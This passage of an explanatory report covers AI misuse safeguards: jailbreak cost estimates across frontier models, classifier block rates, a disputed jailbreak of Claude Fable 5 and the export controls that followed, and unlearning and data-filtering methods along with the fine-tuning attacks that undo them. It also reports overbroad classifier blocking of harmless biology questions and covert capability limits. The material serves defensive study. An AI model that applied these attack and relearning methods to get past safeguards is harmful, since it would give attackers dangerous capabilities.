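Here c is the average price of one attempt, and s is the share of candidates that pass the eight-request trial. Confirming with reasonable confidence that an attack clears the 75% bar takes 103 attempts. w is the share of candidates that pass both stages, so the attacker expects to test 1/w candidates. The factor d is 1 if the successful attacks are all different and larger if many are variations on one idea, because clustered weaknesses are harder to find than the same number of scattered ones.

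Suppose each attempt costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the trial, 2% pass both stages, and d, the correction for near-duplicates, is 1.5. An average candidate then takes 17.5 attempts, or 35 cents. The attacker needs 50 candidates on average, which cost $17.50, or about $26 after multiplying by d.

The price assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and it excludes the attacker's time and the risk of a ban. Timm and colleagues therefore offer it as a way to compare models, not as an estimate of what a jailbreak would cost an outsider. They used an automated judge to decide whether each reply was relevant, compliant and specific, but did not check whether it was correct. Compared with human labels, the judge missed 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2% of failed attempts as jailbreaks, so the counts for the weaker models are probably too low.

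The biggest omission is adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues left them out because of their cost, but acknowledged that they can work especially well on the most robust models. So the result for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is compatible with AISI's record of breaking everything it tests with hours of expert work.

The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a thousand would work, so an attacker should expect to try at least 330 or so. The bound seems to assume that the attacker tests every candidate in full, because it stays at about $14,200 with or without the cheap trial. The trial cuts the median cost across domains from $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5. When the trial is left out for all models, the gap between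 the strongest models and Grok 4.5 is at least fifteenfold, well short of the hundredfold that FAR.AI announced, though the ranking stays the same.

The price for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain needs similar care. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, gives it as $24, but the table in the technical report gives $206.

### What the outer layers contribute

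An attack success rate measures the model together with any classifiers around it. Timm and colleagues also sent all 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak, and recorded how often the company's system blocked a request before the model wrote anything. These block rates partly separate the classifiers' effect from the model's own.

On these plain requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked as safe as GPT-5.6 Sol. Each gave harmful help with one request out of 360, compared with 15 for Grok 4.5 and none for Claude Fable 5. For each domain, the table shows how many plain requests the outer layers stopped, averaged over two sets, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that cost was over $14,200 in every domain.

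| Domain | Grok 4.5, blocked | Grok 4.5, cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro, cost | GPT-5.6 Sol, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 39% | $102 | 1% | $307 | 1% |
| Biological | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | over $14,200 | 90% |
| Radiological and nuclear | 6% | $136 | 0% | $393 | 11% |
| Explosives | 0% | $164 | 0% | $316 | 8% |
| Cyber | 0% | $206 | 0% | $581 | 88% |

The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most requests in advance only in biology, which was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. In the other domains, Gemini 3.1 Pro itself refused nearly all the plain requests, but attacks costing a few hundred dollars overcame those refusals. Partial blocking doesn't seem to help much, since Grok 4.5 was cheapest to jailbreak in the chemical domain, where its system blocked 39% of requests.

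This is only a correlation across a few domains, and the companies may also have put more refusal training into biology. GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't fit the pattern, because its system blocked few chemical, nuclear or explosives requests in advance, yet no attack on those domains was universal. Either its refusal training is much stronger than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, or some other layer, such as a check on the finished reply, caught the attacks. Claude Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in every domain, so the test did not measure how well the model's own refusals would hold up.

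The steep fall in successful jailbreaks that Anthropic reported for its first classifiers is more direct evidence, because that comparison isolates the classifiers' effect. Davies found that one model took 30 times as long to break on biology as on other topics. This supports the same conclusion, since classifiers often cover one topic while the weights are the same for all. Someone who runs a model with public weights can omit the outer layers, and Davies estimates that such models are about 15 times easier to break.

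### One model, two sets of restrictions

Claude Fable 5 is a useful case because Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. In April 2026 the company had limited an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that a public version followed less than three months later. On June 9 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5, which has its cybersecurity restrictions lifted, for the Glasswing group.

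Fable 5 has safety training, so it can decline a request by itself. Separate classifiers screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's replies to train a competitor. If a classifier fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system notifies the user. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

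Falling back to Opus 4.8 is closer to "cannot" than a refusal is, because a refusal is only "will not". When Fable 5 refuses, it still has the capability, and a better prompt could draw it out. Opus 4.8 is less able to help an attacker, however persuasive the prompt. An honest user who triggers the classifier by accident still gets a decent answer.

Anthropic reported at launch that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The rate varied widely by field because the system at first diverted most questions about biology and chemistry, so a biologist would see the fallback far more often than a programmer, who might never see it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered it "sometimes comically" broad.

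Some restrictions were hidden from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic retreated from hidden limits on the model after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Users who don't know that an answer was deliberately weakened can't respond by rephrasing the question or going elsewhere, as they could if they saw a fallback notice.

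### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and it made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

A company might choose to block more harmless requests so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score, and the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 4 for harmful ones. If the classifier blocks everything above 2, it stops 2.3% of harmless requests and misses 2.3% of harmful ones. If the threshold is lowered to 1, it stops 16% of harmless requests and misses about 0.1% of harmful ones.

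Suppose an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the score of a harmful request by 1. The classifier then misses 16% of disguised requests with the line at 2, but only 2.3% with the line at 1. The margin therefore gives some protection against tricks nobody has thought of yet, but it also makes the classifier block more harmless requests from honest users.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should always block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders. They should also block high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Security professionals do this every day, but the system can't yet identify who has permission. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would like to allow most of it but blocks a large part as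 a safety margin. The classifiers should allow benign uses, such as debugging, and any blocks in this group are mistakes.

Before launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test. One of Anthropic's partners sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. These tests measured the classifiers and refusals together. In another Anthropic test, in which nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks.

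Narrower jailbreaks did exist. 0DIN, a firm that pays researchers for jailbreaks, found that 11 techniques from its catalogue worked on Fable 5, compared with 130 on Claude Opus 4.7. It regards 11 as a minimum, because its testing stopped when Fable 5 went offline.

### The Amazon report and the export controls

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended both models for everyone.

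The government had learned of a report in which researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. This could understandably cause alarm, because Anthropic itself rated Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 is the same model, so if its safeguards fail completely, releasing it to the public amounts to releasing Mythos 5.

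Anthropic replied that the method had not come close to that. In its own tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic said the researchers had obtained routine defensive work that fell within the safety margin.

The security researcher Katie Moussouris, who says she is the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report, also denies that a jailbreak occurred. According to Techzine, the method was reportedly little more than a request to fix some code. Techzine also reports that more than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the controls.

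Anthropic's reply is convincing about the harm those particular outputs could do. It is less informative about how far the same approach might have gone with more work, because a test on weaker models can't show what else the method might have drawn out of a stronger one. Few outsiders could check either side's claims without the report.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had been able to find the same vulnerabilities, so in this case the classifier may prevent very little while inconveniencing honest programmers. It would be more useful against a variation of the technique that drew out a capability only Fable 5 has.

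The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The repair took under three weeks and consisted of a new classifier, without a new version of the main model. That speed is a reason to use outer layers, though a developer could not have made the same repair to copies of a model that other people were already running.

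However, developers can fix a jailbreak only if they know about it. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's return, it also launched a programme for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually deal with a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell them.

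### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Part of the trouble in June was that people used the word "jailbreak" for very different things. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers another such argument, in which a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model soon after its release and Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Software security has long had a common scale for rating vulnerabilities, but jailbreaks had none. In discussion with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has drafted a scale for cybersecurity that rates a jailbreak on four criteria.

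| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
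| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The four scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the level is zero regardless of the other scores. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when a jailbreak exploits something that will take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it.

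If Anthropic's account is right, the technique in the Amazon report would rate 0 because it gave an attacker nothing new, even though it was easy to use and perhaps easy to discover. The prices on FAR.AI's leaderboard reflect how broadly an attack works and how hard it is to find, but not how much capability an attacker gains from it.

Adding the scores is debatable. A jailbreak that would help experts enormously but that hardly anyone could find poses little immediate danger, yet it might still get a middling total. The draft makes an exception for zero capability gain but not for this case. The company that wrote the draft had also just lost access to its own product over a jailbreak it considered trivial, which is a reason for others to help set the thresholds.

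The capability criterion does account for whether attackers could get the same result by other means, which a count of broken refusals misses. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. A jailbreak that produces the same finding today rates 0, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

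AISI argues that the cost of building a model with any given capability falls over time, so a dangerous capability that only a few companies have today will later be available from developers who restrict it badly or not at all. Strong restrictions on the leading models can delay attackers' access to it. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, during which defenders can use the capability themselves and prepare for attackers to have it too.

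### From August to December 2026

During the summer, Anthropic worked to reduce false alarms from Fable 5's biology classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules behind the classifier, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks, in which users are sent to another model, fell by about 85%. People can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results without triggering a fallback.

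Some of the improvement came from loosening the restrictions, and some from a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research but doesn't give a miss rate, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from better classification. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic concedes that this leaves Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and is relying on programmes that verify researchers to make up for this.

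Anthropic has kept the two-version design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, again describes one model with two levels of safeguards, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November with the same design.

Newer versions from other companies haven't always been harder to break. Timm and colleagues found that the number of expert attacks that were universal in biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to zero on Grok 4.5, but the number in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

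There have been signs of improvement since. F5 Labs (2026), the research group of a security company, runs a separate ranking, which Claude Fable 5 entered at the top in August and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. In a later edition, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 High is third with 93.31, behind Claude Sonnet 5 (98.00) and Claude Haiku 5.5 (94.61). Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current models, so its high rank fits AISI's finding that robustness has little to do with capability. Grok's rise would also fit FAR.AI's view that companies can fix most of these weaknesses with defences their competitors already use. But F5 Labs uses its own attacks and scoring, so its ranking can't be converted into a price for breaking Grok 4.7.

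## Removing the capability instead

Every restriction described so far leaves the explanation of how to open the lock in the model, and someone with enough time or skill may get it out. Capability removal is meant to leave the model without that explanation. This matters most for models with published weights, because their users can remove every other restriction.

### Unlearning

Unlearning is the cheapest way to attempt this, because it starts from a finished model. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's internal activations on the unwanted subject. Let h(x) be the activations for text x in the model being trained, h₀(x) those in the original model, and u a fixed random vector. In simplified form, training minimises

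‖h(x_bad) − u‖² + α‖h(x_ok) − h₀(x_ok)‖².

The first term pushes activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless target. The second keeps activations for other text at their original values, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

Training can satisfy this formula without removing the facts from the weights, by adding something that blocks them, much like the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this as the root cause of the failures and calls the blocking parts "spurious suppressors". An attacker who fine-tunes the model only has to disable the suppressors, which takes much less training than teaching the model the subject.

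In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used the unlearning method RMU to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Fifty steps of fine-tuning, with about 13 million tokens of biology, restored that knowledge to the level of a model that had never undergone unlearning. The original training text contained roughly ten times as much biology.

Fine-tuning on harmless text can also bring unlearned material back, according to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), so a company could undo the protection by accident. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and earlier ones against 200 steps of fine-tuning, and none of them withstood it. But a developer who keeps the weights and lets customers fine-tune only through its own service can reapply the unlearning update afterwards with little compute. Reapplying it lowered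 scores on hazardous biology questions even in models that had just been trained on the removed material. For published weights, unlearning has much the same weakness as safety-tuning, because the developer can't make people who download them reapply the update.

### Filtering documents

A developer can instead delete the relevant text from the training data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for biology topics chosen as a fairly harmless stand-in for knowledge of biological weapons. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

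Their filter has two stages. A language model compiled a list of technical terms from about 24,500 documents on the subject, and the first stage kept any training document containing fewer than two of those terms. More than 90% of documents passed this stage. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it classified as being about the unwanted topics. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted every document the word list flagged, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The two-stage filter used less than 1% as much computation as training.

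Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On the standard test for this subject, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with an expected 25% for guessing randomly among the four answers. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored near chance on the harder version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

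The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly undid the post-training protection.

That is a large improvement on safety-tuning, which Qi and colleagues broke in six steps. But 305 million tokens is still a small amount, as O'Brien and colleagues concede, about 1/1,800 of what the model had already been trained on. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack takes about ten hours on a single advanced chip and costs $50. The training text may cost far more. Creating the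 documents and test questions used here cost over $200,000, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material would need experts to find or write it.

An attacker might not need to retrain the model. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models used it about as well as unfiltered ones did. Filtering removes facts but not reading comprehension, so a model that has never read about locks could still answer questions about a locksmith's manual that a burglar pastes into the conversation. The burglar could read the manual himself, which limits how much the model adds, but a capable model might save him a lot of work in applying it.

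A post-training method named circuit breaking did help here. It trains the model so that its activations on harmful text no longer resemble the original ones, which also interferes with its use of a supplied passage. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more attacks than either did alone. An attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage got past every combination. (The team also tried adding false biology to the training text, which often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it taught them to exploit clues in the questions.)

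Maiwald and colleagues tested how long filtering lasts in protein language models, which learn to predict missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. Biologists use these models to estimate the effects of mutations. Developers often publish the weights and rely on filtering viral proteins out of the training data for safety. The team trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins. Over that range, accuracy on the effects of viral mutations, measured as a correlation, rose by 0.196 in the unfiltered models but only 0.071 in the filtered ones. Both groups improved equally on other proteins.

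Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored what filtering had removed. The cost grew with the size of the model, but was only $47 to $79 for the largest. Most of the data is public, so the difficulty of obtaining it, which protects a filtered language model, hardly exists here. For most public use, document filtering still seems much stronger than a prohibition, but a skilled attacker with the weights and the right text can reverse it cheaply.

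### Filtering tokens

When training data is filtered by whole documents, an article about farming with one paragraph on a disease must either be deleted, losing the farming material, or kept, letting the model learn about the disease. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from short quotations in English documents. They therefore filtered individual tokens. They tried to remove medicine, which even small models can learn well enough to test, while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

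A classifier marks each token of the training text as medical or not. In one version, called loss masking, the medical tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called removal, also replaces each medical token with a blank marker. Both versions keep the rest of the document. For any given loss of medical knowledge, filtering tokens reduced the model's knowledge of biology less than filtering documents did.

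Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and estimated how much computation an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with token removal, an ordinary model would need one 7,000th of the computation used to train that model. For document filtering, the fraction was about one 30th. The gap widened as models grew, because filtered models improved at medicine more slowly than ordinary ones. The figure of 7,000 needs some caution because it seems to extend the trend well beyond any model they trained. The computation used for the smallest and largest ordinary models probably differed by a factor of only about 900.

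On two sets of medical exam questions, the token-filtered models scored near chance. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model in biology and no worse in other sciences or the humanities. Their answers to patients' questions were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

The 7,000-fold figure measures lost learning during pretraining. The advantage was far smaller when measured by the fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore the medical knowledge. Bringing the largest models up to the ordinary model's level on medical papers took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. A filtered model already knows grammar, chemistry and how scientists write, so it learns medicine much faster than a new model would.

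### Giving dangerous knowledge its own weights

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text. If the filter misses some, the model learns from it, and nobody can tell afterwards which weights it changed. Shilov and colleagues addressed this by reserving part of the network for the unwanted subject from the start of training and deleting that part at the end.

Selective gradient masking divides the training text into three groups. Text labelled as biology may change only a reserved set of weights. Text labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining text, which can include biology that the labelling missed, trains the whole network as usual. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

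The reserved weights also tend to learn the biology in the unlabelled text. Once they begin to specialise, they are the most useful part of the network for predicting a sentence about cells, so training adjusts them most strongly. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish.

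In the Wikipedia model, which had 254 million weights, the masking method reserved one attention head in 32 and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology then took 350 steps of fine-tuning, compared with 50 after RMU. It also took 350 steps after a strict filter that deleted medicine, chemistry and environmental science as well, but the filtered model lost much of its knowledge of those neighbouring subjects. The masking method preserved more of it. Masking required about 5% more training computation to reach the same general ability, whereas a prohibition avoids this extra computation.

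### Detachable modules

Deleting the reserved weights produces a second model with almost no extra work, since the version from before the deletion still has the dangerous knowledge and the developer can give it to trusted users. Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM.

Each layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons. GRAM puts several small blocks beside it, one for each dangerous subject, and adds their outputs:

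h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the layer's input, E₁ is the large shared block, and the other E terms are the modules. Each m is 1 if its block is on and 0 if it is off, and m₁ is always 1. When the model trains on a text about virology, the shared block and the virology module both run. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Sending most of the learning to the module makes the knowledge easier to remove, while letting some into the shared weights makes the subject easier to learn. On general text, training occasionally switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

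The team trained a model with 800 million weights and four modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They compared it with five models trained on separately filtered data, one with none of the four subjects and four with one each. GRAM came close to matching all five with about a fifth as much training. Each module can be turned on or off, which gives 16 combinations, and the modules worked well together even though they had never all been on at once during training. A rival design that added small adapters to a finished model performed worse when several adapters were active.

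GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues measure what a model has learned by finding the point in an ordinary model's training when it had the same loss. With only half of the data labelled, a filtered model matched an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while a GRAM model matched one 60% of the way through, presumably because the modules absorbed the unlabelled text, as the reserved weights had with Spanish. But 60% is still far from zero. Much of what a model needs to predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which no switch can remove without ruining the model.

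In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, GRAM performed similarly to filtering, and both methods removed more of the targeted capability as the models grew. The team trained each model only once at the two largest sizes, and the 5-billion-weight model was unusually good at virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Models trained with either method were similarly resistant to fine-tuning, though the test used only about half a million tokens per subject, far fewer than a serious attacker could obtain.

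A switched-off module is much harder to get around than a refusal, but GRAM makes the model more complex to train and serve. Nobody has yet shown that the module's knowledge stays separate after post-training, which every commercial assistant goes through. Safety-tuning or reinforcement learning could spread that knowledge into the shared weights, or could make the separation sharper.

### Training against the subject

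Filtering gives a model no lesson about the subject it leaves out. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, put some of the deleted text back into pretraining with the sign reversed. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and pretrained on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they took one step that made the most medical documents *harder* to predict. If θ stands for the weights, η for the usual step size, c for the strength of suppression and ℓ for the loss on a medical document, the basic version of that step is

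θ ← θ + cη∇ℓ(θ).

Ordinary training subtracts the gradient ∇ℓ to lower the loss. Gradient ascent adds it instead, which raises the loss but tends to damage a finished model's general abilities. During pretraining, the next 50 ordinary steps can repair much of the damage, and Glarou and Jaggi found that gradient ascent worked better than the six more elaborate objectives they tried.

Training software keeps a running record of recent steps, which affects the next step. When ordinary and suppressing steps shared one record, the model appeared extremely bad at medicine, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished within the first few steps of an attack. Its performance in biology also collapsed. Keeping a separate record for each kind of step avoided most of these problems.

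The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed to reach the level of an unfiltered one. The unlearning row is for a model that had document filtering first and then RMU.

| Method | 113M weights | 224M weights | 521M weights | 1,030M weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
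| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 for the largest model and by less for smaller ones. General ability changed little, but the model lost somewhat more biology knowledge than with document filtering alone.

A hundred thousand tokens is about one novel and 2.09 million is about twenty, so an attack that a student could afford defeated every method in the table. The attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models used far more, 305 million tokens, but those models were larger, and predicting medical papers is probably easier to learn than answering questions about them, since part of it is getting used to how doctors write. On medical questions, the suppressed model was still worse than the document-filtered one when the attack ended.

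### Whether a model must know a danger to refuse it

One objection to removing a capability is that a model needs to understand a danger to recognise it. Without that knowledge, it might answer a harmful question with confident nonsense or miss the harm. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their 1.8-billion-weight models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones.

The model with token removal learned best which questions to refuse. It refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The result therefore supports token removal but counts against document filtering.

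Research on toxic language suggests the opposite. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models pretrained on more toxic text became better at recognising toxicity and represented it more distinctly in their activations. They produced more toxic text at first, but later training could reduce this more easily. Adding toxic text to the pretraining data helped only up to a point. Before any post-training, Sam and colleagues' models were also least safe when all their pretraining text was safe.

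The two findings probably concern different tasks. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can refuse medical questions just by detecting unfamiliar words. Insults are made of familiar words, and recognising them depends on how the words fit together. Consistent with this, the filtered models could tell medical text from other text nearly as well as the unfiltered model, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease.

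A model that had never read about locks could learn to decline questions about them, but it would refuse an apprentice locksmith as well as a burglar. That is acceptable for a subject with almost no legitimate users. If the developer wants the model to help some people and refuse others, the model needs the knowledge both to judge requests and to answer them.

### Facts, tendencies and skills

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensities. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, so deleting those documents removes the facts. Toxicity, or a willingness to comply with harmful requests, doesn't depend on any particular fact, and a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. They examined another group's models, which had been pretrained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning. A prompt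 containing examples of bad behaviour could also make them behave badly.

Broad skills are even harder to remove. A model learns to persuade from novels, advertisements, court judgments and forum arguments, and a filter that removed all of those would leave very little to train on. Programming poses the same problem because most of it is dual-use. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

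The researchers' cybersecurity module held what the model had learned from security research papers, while ordinary code stayed in the shared part of the network. They measured how well the model predicted such papers but did not test whether it could break into computer systems. Switching the module off would make a model worse at discussing published attacks, but a model that programs well might still work out many of them from the code.

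### Mistakes in the labels

All these methods rely on a classifier to decide which text is dangerous. For the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance*, Shilov and colleagues cite a recall of 98%, meaning it catches 98% of dangerous documents, and a precision of 44%, meaning 44% of the documents it catches are dangerous. If a million documents included 10,000 dangerous ones, the filter would remove 9,800 of them, miss 200, and also remove about 12,500 harmless documents.

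Losing the harmless documents has a downside but is probably acceptable, since O'Brien and colleagues measured no drop in unrelated subjects and expect better classifiers to remove fewer of them. The 200 harmful documents the filter misses are more worrying, because larger models learn more from each example. Shilov and colleagues also point to evidence that the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. A filter that is good enough for today's model may therefore let too much through for a larger one.

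Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small number of errors made filtering much less effective. If the model was large enough, lowering the classifier's threshold so that it removed far more text made up for a poor classifier, but reduced the model's general ability somewhat. They also note that their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, which is a problem because a developer building the world's most capable model has no better model to do the labelling.

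### What defenders lose

A vaccine researcher needs the virology that a filter removes, so a model that exists only in a filtered version would help them far less. With GRAM, a company could reduce this problem by switching on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leaving it off for everyone else. Anthropic similarly gives approved organisations Mythos instead of Fable.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement that makes use of a weakness of filtering. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt, so a developer could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only when a trusted user is asking. Rathi and Radford propose training the missing material back into a restricted version of the model, which they expect to be affordable for a developer. Either approach might give specialists a weaker tool, because models may learn a subject less well when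 it is added after pretraining than when it is included throughout. None of this helps researchers who rely on published weights and can't get approval, or a small hospital that nobody has thought to approve.

### Rebuilding what was removed

A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models fine-tuned only on the results of individual coin flips could state whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x), could define f and calculate its inverse. No training document stated either answer, and the models did not write out any reasoning. If hints about a dangerous technique are scattered across thousands of harmless papers, a filter that checks each paper separately will pass them all.

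Unlearning has the same gap. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes research on "deep unlearning", which tries to remove enough of the supporting facts that the model can no longer infer the target. For the burglar's question, deleting the instructions for opening the lock would not be enough if the model retained the facts about pins, springs and the turning of the cylinder. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested five unlearning methods and found that models often still revealed more in response to questions requiring several steps of inference than to direct questions.

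Maiwald and colleagues recovered some of a filtered protein model's lost ability to predict the effects of viral mutations by fine-tuning it only on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of the gap between it and the original unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model still did worse when both were fine-tuned.

*Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) is the most literal test of whether a model can rediscover knowledge left out of its training data. It trained a model with 110 million weights whose astronomy texts all put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model occasionally wrote a phrase suggesting that the Earth moves, but never developed this into a coherent account. Because a model that small can hardly sustain an argument about anything, its failure is only weak evidence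 that a larger model would also fail.

All of the language models in these removal experiments were small, with at most 6.9 billion weights, and none was a leading reasoning model. Up to that size, filtering removed more as models grew. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that the filter misses or that the model finds with a search tool. They think filtering would still be useful in that case. A model that has to work out a dangerous procedure step by step gives a classifier much more to detect than one that recalls it, as long as the model writes the steps where the classifier can read them.
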